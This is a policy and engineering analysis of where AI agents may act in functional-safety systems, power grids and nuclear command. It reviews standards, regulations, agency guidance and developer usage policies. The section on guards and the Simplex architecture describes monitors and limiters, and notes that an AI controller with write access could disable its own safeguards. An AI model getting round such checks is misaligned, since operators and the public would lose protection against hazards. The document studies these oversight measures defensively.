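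The summary gives the right grades, but the entry covers less than the summary suggests. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' word-for-word edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety, confirms that the entry's full name is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The entries around it are also ways for software to cope with a fault, by retrying a failed operation, falling back to reduced service or reconfiguring a system while it runs. Part 7 of the standard, which describes the techniques, is written for AI whose rules engineers could derive from the specification and check against it. That fits the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s much better than neural networks.

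So the entry doesn't cover all AI. A neural network that decided when to trip the inlet valve would not be correcting a software fault, and no line in the table names such a network.

A designer can still use a technique that the standard marks "not recommended", but is supposed to explain why during safety planning and agree the reasons with the assessor, who independently judges whether the system meets the standard. The designer has the same duty when leaving out a technique that the standard highly recommends. Whoever wants to use AI therefore has to justify it, but an assessor who accepts the reasons can allow it.

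Lundteigen nevertheless writes that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI. As a reading of the table that is too strong, but as a description of what a designer would face it is close to the truth. The rest of the standard asks for properties that a trained model is unlikely to have:

- An explicit specification. A trained model's specification is largely implicit in its training data.
- Freedom from design faults. Reviewers can't read through a model as they would a conventional program.
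- Simplicity. The standard restricts what safety software may contain so that engineers can fully verify it.
- Predictable behaviour. A model may do something unexpected if its training data was incomplete or conditions have changed.

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, describes a gap between the methods used to build AI and those in conventional safety standards. It calls for designers to fill the gap with "alternative safety arguments", and recommends precaution where the consequences could be severe and uncertainty is high. For the worst hazards, this advice seems hard to reconcile with letting an AI agent decide whether to shut down.

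History offers an argument for allowing AI in safety functions. Lundteigen recalls that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many engineers objected to using them for safety because software was less transparent than hardwired relays, its faults could stay hidden for years, and people could change it too easily. Software eventually gained acceptance, and the objections to AI today are almost identical.

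Software won acceptance in safety functions partly because the industry made it simpler. Engineers stopped using program loops, used libraries of certified functions and checked their tools. Nobody has yet found a comparable way to simplify a large language model, and an agent without discretion would be of little use anyway.

### The third edition

A new edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the final vote on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC gives the same date for Part 3. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*What is IEC 61508?*). Until then, designers have to work with the 2010 edition.

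The list of main changes to Part 1 includes a clarification on AI in the scope, but the list for Part 3 doesn't mention AI. BSI, Britain's national standards body, has a more detailed draft of Part 1 on its website, titled *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. Under that draft, the standard applies to AI that engineers can develop and check by existing methods. If existing methods are only partly adequate, the designer must also meet the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate document. The draft does not extend the standard to AI for which no adequate methods exist.

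A note in the draft could confuse buyers because it allows a SIL for hardware that runs an AI model, even when the model is of a kind that nobody knows how to verify. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully sell a "SIL 3" computer for running AI agents, although the certificate would provide no evidence about the agents' decisions.

### Where the AI sits and how well engineers can check it

The draft takes its categories from TR 5469, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC published in January 2024. The categories cover three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a non-AI safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. They also distinguish finer levels of AI influence. The pressure-vessel examples are illustrative.

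| Usage level | The AI's position | At the pressure vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make automatic decisions | Decides when to shut the inlet valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | Diagnoses a sticking valve |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | Helps to write or check the trip logic |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Runs ordinary control and changes how often the SIS must act |
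| D | Outside it, with enough separation to have no effect | Plans deliveries on an isolated computer |

The other axis is the class of technology. In class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. In class II, engineers can identify extra methods to supplement those standards and reduce the risk enough. In class III, no known methods would reduce the risk enough. TR 5469 places deep learning models in class II or III. It doesn't classify AI agents built on large language models, but class III seems to fit them best at present.

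For class III, the table of combinations lists no adequate approach at any level from A1 to C. The plant may rely on ordinary risk reduction only at level D. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning while it operates. At levels closer to the safety function, developers must finish the training beforehand.

KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article by two experts from a German institute for occupational safety, criticised this scheme while it was still a draft. The classes depend on whether safety standards can handle a technology, not on the features of the technology itself, even though the report was written because safety standards didn't handle AI. The usage levels also ignore how dangerous the whole system is, so AI that trips a small pump and AI that trips a reactor can both be A1.

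Both criticisms are fair. A regulator couldn't tell from the definition which products belong in class III, and products could move out of the class as methods improve. Such a definition is reasonable for engineering guidance but awkward in a legal ban, which needs a boundary people can recognise.

TR 5469 contains no binding requirements. TS 22440 is meant to supply them, and it covers the same three uses, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. If the new IEC 61508 comes out before TS 22440, designers using class II technology will have to meet requirements that aren't yet final.

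### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is binding and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It covers products such as presses and industrial robots and deals directly with machine learning in safety functions.

The EU Machinery Regulation allows safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, but it lists them as high-risk products. An independent body must assess their compliance, whereas manufacturers of many other machines can assess their own. The same requirement applies to machinery with this kind of safety system built in.

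The regulation also limits what a machine may change through learning. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. Self-evolving control systems must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. For software-based safety systems, the machine must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

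The term "self-evolving" clearly covers a component that keeps learning after installation. It is less clear how the term applies to a neural network whose training ended before the sale, or to an agent whose model never changes but whose behavior does because it keeps notes. An exclusion zone would be safer if it defined the barred software by what it can decide rather than by whether it learns.

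### A simple guard around a complex controller

Most of the difficulties so far come from putting AI inside the safety function. Engineers can avoid them by letting AI run the process and having a simple non-AI system that can override it.

TR 5469 describes two ways to guard against unsafe AI behavior. In one, a monitor watches the AI and hands control to a simpler back-up if something looks unsafe. The back-up may just turn the power off. In the other, a limiter passes on the AI's commands only while they stay within a safe range. If that range is very narrow, the AI has nothing useful left to decide.

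The guard must act early enough for the system to reach a safe state. Suppose a petrol tank's level rises by one percentage point a minute at full flow, and its inlet valve takes four minutes to close. The level will rise about two more points while the valve closes, so even with a perfect sensor, the guard has to take over at 88% to keep the level below 90%.

The best-known version of this idea is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and decision logic that switches to the simple one before the process reaches a state from which it cannot recover. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose back-up flight controller used control laws from the older 747. The complex controller must have no write access to the other two parts, because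 it could otherwise disable its own safeguards, as in the 200-fold example.

With Simplex, replacing the model also doesn't have to restart the safety record, because the evidence about the guard remains valid as long as the new model can't do anything the guard wasn't designed to handle.

The standards already assume that ordinary control will fail, which is a strong argument against banning AI from it altogether. In the pressure vessel example, a ban that halved the number of control failures would cut the burst rate from 5 to 2.5 in a million per year, while keeping an agent out of the SIS prevents an increase of up to 200-fold.

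TR 5469 complicates this argument, though. An agent running the vessel's ordinary control changes how often the SIS must act, which puts it at level C, and there is no adequate approach for class III technology at that level. The plant could probably get around this by claiming no safety benefit from the agent. It would assume a pessimistic rate of control failures, design the SIS for that rate and check that the agent's failure rate stays below it. A limiter between the agent and the valve would help keep the failure rate down.

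A guard also needs a safe state that it can put the system into. Closing a valve makes a petrol tank safe, but cutting the supply in a power grid may itself be the harm people want to avoid.

A safety function protects only against hazards that somebody thought of, and each one deals with a specific event, such as high pressure in one vessel. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for a conventional controller can concentrate on a valve that opens too far or not far enough. An agent with access to the whole site might send gas to the wrong vessel, or start two jobs that are dangerous only in combination, while every reading stays within its limits. Before an agent takes over ordinary control, the hazard analysts should assume that it may issue any command its write access allows, in any order and at the worst possible time.

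## What may AI agents do in power grids and other physical infrastructure?

A power grid has to match generation to demand at every moment, so it can't settle into a safe state the way a petrol tank does when its valves close. Control loops running at very different speeds keep generation and demand in balance. Fixed programs already run the fastest loops without any AI agent, while people still handle most of the slowest.

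### Grid control by timescale

Protection is the fastest loop. If a tree falls on a transmission line, the current jumps. A device called a protection relay detects the jump and signals a circuit breaker to open, usually in less than a tenth of a second. The relay follows settings that an engineer chose beforehand.

Frequency control takes seconds. The generators on a grid turn in step, and in North America they produce alternating current at 60 cycles a second (60 Hz). If a power station fails, the others slow down as they give up some of the energy in their spinning parts. Suppose the running generators total 50,000 MW, their spinning parts store 200,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, and a 1,000 MW station fails. The frequency starts to fall at

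60 × 1,000 ÷ (2 × 200,000) = 0.15 Hz per second

If relays begin to disconnect customers at 59.3 Hz, the other power stations have less than five seconds to respond. They respond through governors, which follow a rule as simple as the one at the tank. A common setting raises a generator's output by its full capacity for a 3 Hz drop, and by proportionally less for a smaller one. The grid has lost 2% of its generation, so the frequency settles 0.06 Hz (2% of 3 Hz) below normal, at 59.94 Hz, if the other generators have enough spare capacity.

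Automatic generation control then brings the frequency back to 60 Hz. Every few seconds, a program in the control room checks the frequency and the power flows to neighbouring grids against their targets, and sends small corrections to selected power stations. Dispatch is a slower process in which another program, typically every five minutes, calculates the cheapest mix of generation that meets the expected demand without overloading any line. Switching means opening and closing breakers in a set order, for example to isolate a line so that a crew can repair it. Engineers may plan switching weeks ahead.

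| Loop | Usual timescale | What decides now | Where an agent could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Under 0.1 seconds | Relays with fixed settings | Changing the settings |
| Frequency response | Seconds | Governors and battery controllers with fixed rules | Changing the rules, or commanding many batteries at once |
| Automatic generation control | Every few seconds | A control-room program | Choosing which power stations take part |
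| Dispatch | About five minutes | An optimisation program that operators supervise | Supplying forecasts, or setting output targets |
| Switching and maintenance | Minutes to weeks | Engineers and operators, with some automatic restoration | Drafting or issuing switching orders |

An agent that needs even one second to choose an action is too slow to clear a short circuit, but it could still badly impair protection by changing the settings in advance. In the slower control loops, it has time to issue the commands itself. Water and gas networks generally allow even more time, because their tanks and pipes store water and gas.

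An AI model can also affect dispatch without issuing commands. If it forecasts demand on this grid 2% too low, the dispatch program schedules 1,000 MW too little generation, which is as much as the failed power station supplied. The shortfall would develop gradually, and reserves would normally cover it.

### Where AI already advises or commands

AI controls some equipment at the edges of the grid. Zhu (2026), in *人工智能与能源双向赋能 全链条重塑能源发展格局*, reports on a "direct-control" AI virtual power plant in Suzhou, China. A virtual power plant runs many small devices together as if they were one power station. The Suzhou system controls commercial air conditioning, batteries and vehicle-charging stations, and cut demand by 30 MW within five minutes. On the example grid, a cut that small would shift the settled frequency by less than 0.002 Hz.

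An AI agent can also schedule the batteries at a single site. *AI helps boost energy sector's smart shift* (2026), by the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, describes a plant manager telling a system called WHES OS to put production first the next afternoon and charge the batteries in the morning, when power is cheap. The agent produces a complete schedule within seconds. CCPIT calls the system an "autonomous decision-maker", but the agent commands the batteries only if they follow the schedule without further approval; if the manager has to accept it first, the agent is making a proposal.

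Outside the grid, the learned controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant also command equipment. Zhu describes AI at the Dongtan coal mine in Shandong that watches video for safety violations and equipment faults and alerts people with lights and alarms, but does not operate the mine's machinery.

For the bulk grid, AI mostly advises. China's "Yudian" large model tracks changes in wind and solar output and helps draft dispatch plans. ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives operators real-time recommendations, with the stated aim of helping them make faster and better-informed decisions.

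Advice can matter a great deal when operators have little else to go on. In the hours before the August 2003 blackout, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The software could not open any breakers, but when it failed, operators didn't realise that the alarms had stopped and lost track of the condition of their grid.

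Protection has the most obvious technical case for AI of any control loop, and the least room for error. IEEE PES PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection* lists neural networks that detect high-impedance faults among its emerging applications. Such a fault can occur when a broken power line lies on dry ground. The fault may draw too little current to trip an ordinary relay, yet still start a fire or kill someone. A narrow model that detects these faults can't choose among tools as an agent can, so a ban on agents shouldn't accidentally rule it out.

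The Chinese government's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025), issued with the National Energy Administration, calls for exploring AI in dispatch control as well as in decision support. It also calls for virtual power plants that generate their own control instructions, and for agents that sense, decide and act autonomously to look after power equipment. The planned dispatch applications include handling extreme emergencies, where there is the least past experience to learn from. The government wants at least five specialised large models in deep use across the energy industry by 2027.

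The National Energy Administration's *关于发布“人工智能+”能源高价值场景清单和组织开展试点申报工作的通知* (2026) lists 51 high-value uses of AI in energy and invites companies to propose trials. One of these uses, generating and assessing plans for the grid's future layout, needs no write access.

### What the official guidance permits and discourages

Nine agencies from seven countries wrote the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology. CISA and its partners match typical uses of AI to the levels of an industrial network:

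- At level 0, sensors and other field devices supply data for training models.
- At level 1, small pre-trained models in local controllers can balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state.
- At level 2, models look for early signs of faulty equipment and alert operators.
- At level 3, models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions.
- At levels 4 and 5, the business networks, language models and AI agents improve workflows and analyse data.

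The list of established and potential uses mentions agents by name only at the top levels, but an operator who put an agent at level 2 would not be breaking a rule. The top levels also include software for the autonomous defence of industrial networks, which could reach equipment at much lower levels.

CISA advises that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. The advice concerns physical safety, so it plainly covers a relay that protects people from a fallen line. It is less clear whether it covers a dispatch decision that could overload a line half an hour later.

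The advice to limit active control without a human in the loop is based on concerns about safety and delay. CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Yet the agencies also plan for AI that actively updates control logic, and they recommend safety thresholds, alternative sensors and points where a person can step in. In the tank example, such an AI would rewrite the valve rule, which is more dangerous than moving the valve. The guidance therefore discourages active control but does not rule out even its riskiest form.

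CISA advises operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before using AI, and to keep a way of returning to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should also be able to switch off the AI features that vendors build into equipment. Staff need to practice running equipment without AI, because they can lose that skill if they rely on it.

All of this is voluntary, and none of it overrides existing law.

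The May 2026 guidance on agents is worded more strictly. Six agencies from five countries, led by the Australian Signals Directorate, recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. Commanding a transmission breaker is not a low-risk task, so an operator who followed this advice literally would keep agents out of every grid control loop whose failure could black out a city.

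The detailed recommendations are closer to graded autonomy. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before any high-impact action. The system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval. For high-stakes actions, the agencies suggest requiring agreement among several agents as well as human approval, which implies that agents may do some high-stakes work.

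The two parts are consistent if the restriction to low-risk tasks is temporary. The agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature, and to increase an agent's independence in stages. They don't say how mature those practices and standards must be to justify giving an agent control of a breaker. Their guidance is mainly about office and business systems, and refers readers to the December document for industrial ones.

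### What binding rules add

Large parts of the North American grid must meet standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover cybersecurity. In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, the blogger Tom Alrich points out that nearly all the CIP standards predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against it.

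Grid security standards may still restrict AI agents. One standard, CIP-004, requires background checks and training for people with electronic access to important grid systems. Alrich reports that some well-known people in grid security want new rules that would let agents qualify for such access, and strongly opposes the idea. But CIP-004 wasn't written to ban AI, and a utility could argue that an agent doesn't need a background check because it is software, like the program that already runs automatic generation control.

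A separate NERC standard requires grid control rooms to staff their real-time positions with certified operators. This ensures that a qualified person is present, but not that they approve each command.

The CIP standards apply to systems that could affect the grid within 15 minutes, which Alrich reads as excluding a language model that only advises an authorised operator. On that reading, an operator could follow an AI system's instructions all day without bringing the system under the standards. Alrich sees little risk in this unless operators follow AI blindly. The 2003 blackout suggests that operators can also make serious mistakes when they trust a system without realising it is faulty.

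Alrich argues for a ban on the grounds that nobody can fully audit a language model or permanently fix its faults, while the grid needs "100% certainty". No part of the grid has ever met that standard. Relays sometimes trip healthy lines, and operators make mistakes. The difficulty of auditing a model is a better argument, because it makes it hard for a utility to learn from one failure how to prevent the next.

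The standards are changing slowly. In March, FERC (2026), the US federal energy regulator, approved CIP-003-11, which strengthens cybersecurity for "low-impact" grid systems, those that matter little individually but could matter a lot if many failed together. *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) describes NERC's review of the CIP standards, which looks for gaps that AI and other new technologies create. A NERC vice president quoted by the American Public Power Association says the grid is changing faster than the standards. For now, utilities must follow cybersecurity rules, but they have no rule about which decisions they may hand to an agent.

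The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. High-risk AI is legal, but its providers must manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. Providers of infrastructure AI can generally assess their own compliance.

It is unclear whether this category covers an agent in charge of dispatch. The Act's 2024 text defines a safety component partly as one whose failure endangers people or property, which would include such an agent. But an explanatory recital describes safety components of infrastructure as things that protect it and are "not necessary in order for the system to function", and dispatch is necessary. On that narrower reading, the Act would regulate a model that monitors water pressure and raises an alarm,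 but not an agent that runs the pumps.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The regulation also amends the Machinery Regulation, according to its full title in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

US state law adds few restrictions. Montana's law lets deployers decide what an agent may command. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to the developers of the most powerful models, not to how utilities use them.

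China's May 2026 policy on agents has the most promising structure for an exclusion zone. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, it calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only users may make, those that need a user's authorisation and those that agents may make alone. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to determine where agents may operate, and to use registration, testing and product recalls. A regulator could use these powers to prevent agents from operating circuit breakers.

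However, the policy does not oblige a regulator to do so. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes the policy as guidelines, which also call for developing agents for power dispatching and grid maintenance. Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". The policy gives users the final say over what agents do, but the user of a dispatch agent would presumably be the grid company, not the people who lose power if the agent fails.

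### What AI developers allow

A developer's usage policy can restrict agents where the law doesn't. Companies revise these policies often, and the versions from 2024 and 2025 differed widely. Meta's Llama 4 policy came closest to a flat ban, prohibiting the models' use in operating critical infrastructure. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited automating high-stakes decisions about critical infrastructure without human review.

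Anthropic's September 2025 policy prohibited using Claude to disrupt power grids or water treatment. Its requirements for high-risk uses, such as review by a qualified professional, covered fields like law and healthcare but not running a grid. Google's December 2024 policy required human supervision for automated decisions that harm people's rights in high-risk fields, but its examples did not include infrastructure.

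An agent that proposes a dispatch change for an operator to approve could therefore comply with OpenAI's policy and break Meta's. This might encourage a utility to choose a developer based on its usage terms. Meta also had the least ability to enforce its rule, since anyone who downloads one of its models can run it on their own computers without Meta seeing what it does. A company that hosts its own model can see the agent's requests, but it may not be able to tell whether a command called "set_output" goes to a simulator or a power station. Usage policies are a useful extra barrier, but regulators shouldn't rely on them.

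### Which grid commands belong in an exclusion zone?

The six tests for a flat ban give different answers for different loops.

**Protection.** Agents should not command protection relays or change their settings. Relays act too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake, and a failure to trip can kill someone or destroy a transformer that takes months to replace. A wrong setting can also go unnoticed until the next fault, as the unlocked lever at Buncefield went unnoticed until a tank overflowed. If an agent sent the same bad setting to a thousand relays, they could all fail in the same storm.

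The ban would have little downside, because agents are too slow to make the trip decision anyway and engineers could still use AI to suggest settings. But fixed logic can also disconnect lines by mistake. In 2003, a relay disconnected an important Ohio line because it registered heavy load and low voltage as a short circuit, and the blackout then spread. A ban on agents should still allow narrow models that engineers have shown to detect faults better than fixed logic.

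**Frequency control.** What an agent may do depends on how much power it can move. Agents should stay out of the governors' rules, the relays that disconnect customers and automatic generation control, where simple programs already work and a mistake affects the whole grid within seconds. An agent controlling one home battery could do little harm by comparison, but 200,000 batteries of 5 kW each add up to 1,000 MW. If an agent switched them all from full discharge to full charge, the grid would suddenly be 2,000 MW short. On the example grid, the frequency would start to fall at 0.3 Hz per second, fast enough to reach 59.3 Hz in less than three seconds if nothing else responded.

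A cap on the power that an agent can switch at once makes more sense than a ban on all battery control. Suzhou's 30 MW would fit under a cap of, say, 100 MW. Regulators would have to apply the cap across companies as well, because 50 virtual power plants of 30 MW each add up to 1,500 MW. If they all ran the same model, they might all make the same mistake at the same moment.

The case for banning AI agents is weakest for dispatch, provided something checks their decisions. Most mistakes last only until the next run, five minutes later. Even at 105,120 runs a year, the 6 million clean decisions from the earlier example would take 57 years. Grid operators can shorten this by reducing the worst possible loss. They already use programs that simulate the failure of each major line or power station and check whether the rest of the grid would cope. Such a program could serve as an enforcement point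 and reject any plan that fails, provided the agent has no write access to it.

If the checker cut the worst loss from $10 billion to $1 million, the agent would break even at a failure rate of 5 in 1,000. Showing that the agent fails no more often than this takes 600 decisions without a failure, or about two days of dispatch. Two mild days in April would be very poor evidence of how the agent would perform in a heatwave, so a regulator should ask for at least a year of decisions, with simulations of rarer conditions. The checker also can't catch a bad forecast if it uses the same forecast as the agent.

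Some dispatch orders still belong in the exclusion zone. When supply runs short, operators may order utilities to cut off customers, and outages in extreme heat or cold can kill people. These emergencies are too rare for any agent to build a track record, and restarting a grid after a total blackout is even rarer.

Agents should not issue switching orders on the transmission grid. Reconnecting a line while a crew is working on it can kill the crew, and each job differs from the last, so an agent's safe record on one line is weak evidence that it will be safe on another. Speed is rarely a reason to use an agent. Planned work can wait a few minutes for an operator, and where customers need power back quickly, some local networks already use fixed logic to isolate a fault and restore power to customers outside the faulted section.

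An agent could still draft the order and compare it with the network diagram. It could be especially helpful for spotting a missing step, such as earthing a line. The crew's own locks and earthing connections should remain in place whoever writes the order, because they protect the crew even when the order is wrong.

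## What do the bans on AI in nuclear command forbid?

Nearly all government statements on AI in nuclear command leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to a person. They differ on the steps before and after that decision, and most are not binding. Governments have still found it easier to agree on a limit for AI in nuclear command, where nobody can recall a launched missile, than in any other control loop.

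### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people and systems that warn of an attack, support the decision and transmit orders for nuclear weapons. Suppose another country fires land-based missiles at the United States. They would arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in less than 15. The American response has seven steps:

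1. **Warning.** Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines, and radars pick up the missiles some minutes later.
2. **Assessment.** Officers judge whether the attack is real and where it is heading.
3. **Options and targeting.** An officer briefs the president on possible responses. Planners chose the targets and weapons for most of them long before.
4. **Decision.** The president decides, and nobody else has to agree. A president can also order a nuclear strike when there has been no warning at all.
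5. **Authentication.** The president reads out a code from a card, which proves to officers at the Pentagon who is speaking.
6. **Transmission.** The officers send a short coded order to the crews of missiles, submarines or bombers.
7. **Launch.** The crews check the order against codes in their own safes and fire.

The first three steps use up so much of the time that the president might have less than ten minutes for the fourth.

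An AI agent could take part in any step of nuclear command. It might merge satellite and radar data into one estimate, draft attack options, or route the order around damaged communication links. A ban that mentions only "the decision" does not forbid any of those roles.

### Which steps do US rules reserve for people?

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a Biden administration policy statement, covers the most steps in nuclear command. In it, the administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers warning, assessment and targeting, and "executing" covers everything after the decision. But requiring a human in the loop is weaker than banning AI, because software could still do nearly all the work of assessing an attack as long as an officer took some part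 in it.

A posture review also doesn't bind the next administration. In October 2024, a framework that accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 turned the promise into a prohibition on AI uses that would remove the human. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably included the framework. The new memorandum ordered a replacement policy and a classified annex within 90 days. A similar prohibition may therefore exist in secret, but a ban meant to reassure other countries is not much use if they can't see it.

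The one relevant provision Congress has passed, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It gives three examples of what to protect: how the weapons function, how messages from commanders are checked, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The provision covers authentication and launch fairly well but leaves out warning and targeting. It is also only a statement of policy, with no penalty and no restriction on spending.

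The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023 would have had more force, because it would have barred federal spending on any autonomous weapon system that launched a nuclear weapon, or selected targets for one, without "meaningful human control". The bill had sponsors from both parties but expired without becoming law when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The idea returned in 2026 in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This flat ban would cover only one step out of seven, so an agent could still interpret the radar data, choose the targets and send the order.

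Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would bar the Defense Department from using AI to select nuclear targets or to execute a launch or detonation. Read literally, the ban covers the steps before and after the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but not the decision itself. Another part of the bill partly addresses this omission by making it department policy that AI may not replace accountable human judgement in the use of force. Combining Gillibrand's text with the Senate committee's would work better than using either alone.

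Gillibrand's bill also has a drafting problem. One section prohibits AI for nuclear targeting and launch, but an earlier section lists the same two uses among "high-consequence" applications, which a senior official can approve for deployment after testing and legal review. The prohibition should take precedence, since passing a review doesn't make a forbidden act legal. But a lawyer for the department could ask why Congress would set up an approval process for something that nobody may approve. Congress could remove the conflict by deleting one line from the list.

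| Text | What it reserves for people | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Some part in every critical step from warning to launch | Statement by the previous administration |
| Defence act for 2025 | A human action in carrying out the decision | Law, but only a statement of policy |
| 2023 Block Nuclear Launch bill | Meaningful control of target selection and launch | Never enacted |
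| Senate committee's text for 2027 | The decision | Not enacted |
| Gillibrand's bill | Target selection and launch | Not enacted |

The 2027 defence act has had unusual difficulty getting through Congress. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier because of the war in Iran, and the House had arranged to attach a disputed voting bill to its own. On 15 October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing a House bill with a Senate committee draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to add limits on AI to the act.

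There is no sign that the act has passed since then. If the full Senate approves its committee's text, the two chambers will still have to agree on a single version, and negotiators could drop the nuclear provision.

### Directive 3000.09 is a review process

Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not prohibit any kind of weapon, although people often cite it as the American ban on "killer robots". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on. Anyone in the department who wants to build one has to get it through a review.

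The review happens twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all have to approve the weapon. Before the military fields it, the weapon needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The weapon has to work as expected against an enemy who is trying to fool it, and break off its attack or ask for instructions if it can't stay within the time and area that its commander intended. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

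Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. The missile defence exemption follows the same reasoning as automatic protection on a power grid, because the system has only seconds to react.

All weapons under the directive must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department has never defined "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) says the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting. Its author reads the directive as meaning that the military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but notes that the department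 has never said so directly. If that is right, it is because no such weapon has passed the review, and three signatures could authorise one.

Sometimes only an operating procedure keeps a weapon from being classed as autonomous. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole attack by itself. In 2023 its chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. A military in a hurry could drop that step without changing the drone. For the tank, the equivalent would be an agent that has write access to the valve but is instructed not to use it.

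The directive does even less to restrict AI in nuclear command. It exempts cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon, so an agent that assessed radar tracks or drafted a strike plan would not need the review. Just Security argues that "agentic warfare", a contractor's term for AI that plans and carries out operations in several steps, also doesn't clearly fit any of the directive's categories.

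An older set of Pentagon safety standards goes further, requiring positive measures to prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching a nuclear weapon without orders from a competent authority. An AI agent that launched on its own initiative would already break those standards, just as a rogue officer would. The standards give less protection against a government that gives an agent the authority to launch, so a statute would have to cover that case.

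NSPM-11 also ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending when Just Security's article appeared on 24 July, and no new version seems to have become public by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the department's plans for a new command for drones and robots, which should start operating by October 2027.

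The new directive's contents are hard to predict. The memorandum calls for faster adoption and fewer barriers, but also for AI that respects the chain of command. If Congress passed the Senate committee's draft, the existing review would become law, and the department could no longer weaken the review just by reissuing its own directive.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can also try to restrict the military by contract. Nguyen and Horowitz describe one such attempt in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its AI model, Claude, in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors.

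Anthropic didn't give up its limits, but they failed to create an exclusion zone because the customer could buy AI from another company. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so a developer can keep only its own model out of a weapon.

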